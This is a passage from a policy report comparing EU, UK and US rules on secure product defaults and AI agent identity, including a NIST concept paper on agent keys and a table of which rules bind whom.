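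Entries on that list need a catalogue number. If a maker persuades the catalogue's maintainers that an unsafe default is a design choice and they withdraw its number, agencies get no deadline for fixing the default.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how organizations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke the agents' keys, but it sets no requirements. NIST accepted comments until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Galluzzo was due to present NIST's next steps at a conference on November 10.

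| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, secure defaults | Makers of commercial products | From December 11, 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting exploited flaws | Makers of commercial products | Since September 11, 2026 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators in listed sectors, including many cloud providers | Yes, through national laws |
| UK password ban | Makers and sellers of consumer devices | Since April 29, 2024 |
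| CISA directives on exploited flaws | US federal civilian agencies, as operators | Yes |
| CISA secure-by-default guidance | Makers | No |
| CISA agentic AI guidance | Mainly operators | No |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Nobody yet | No |

None of these rules requires a private American company to set a master key on a gateway it runs only for its own use in the United States, but its contracts, its insurer or the privacy laws that cover its data may require it.
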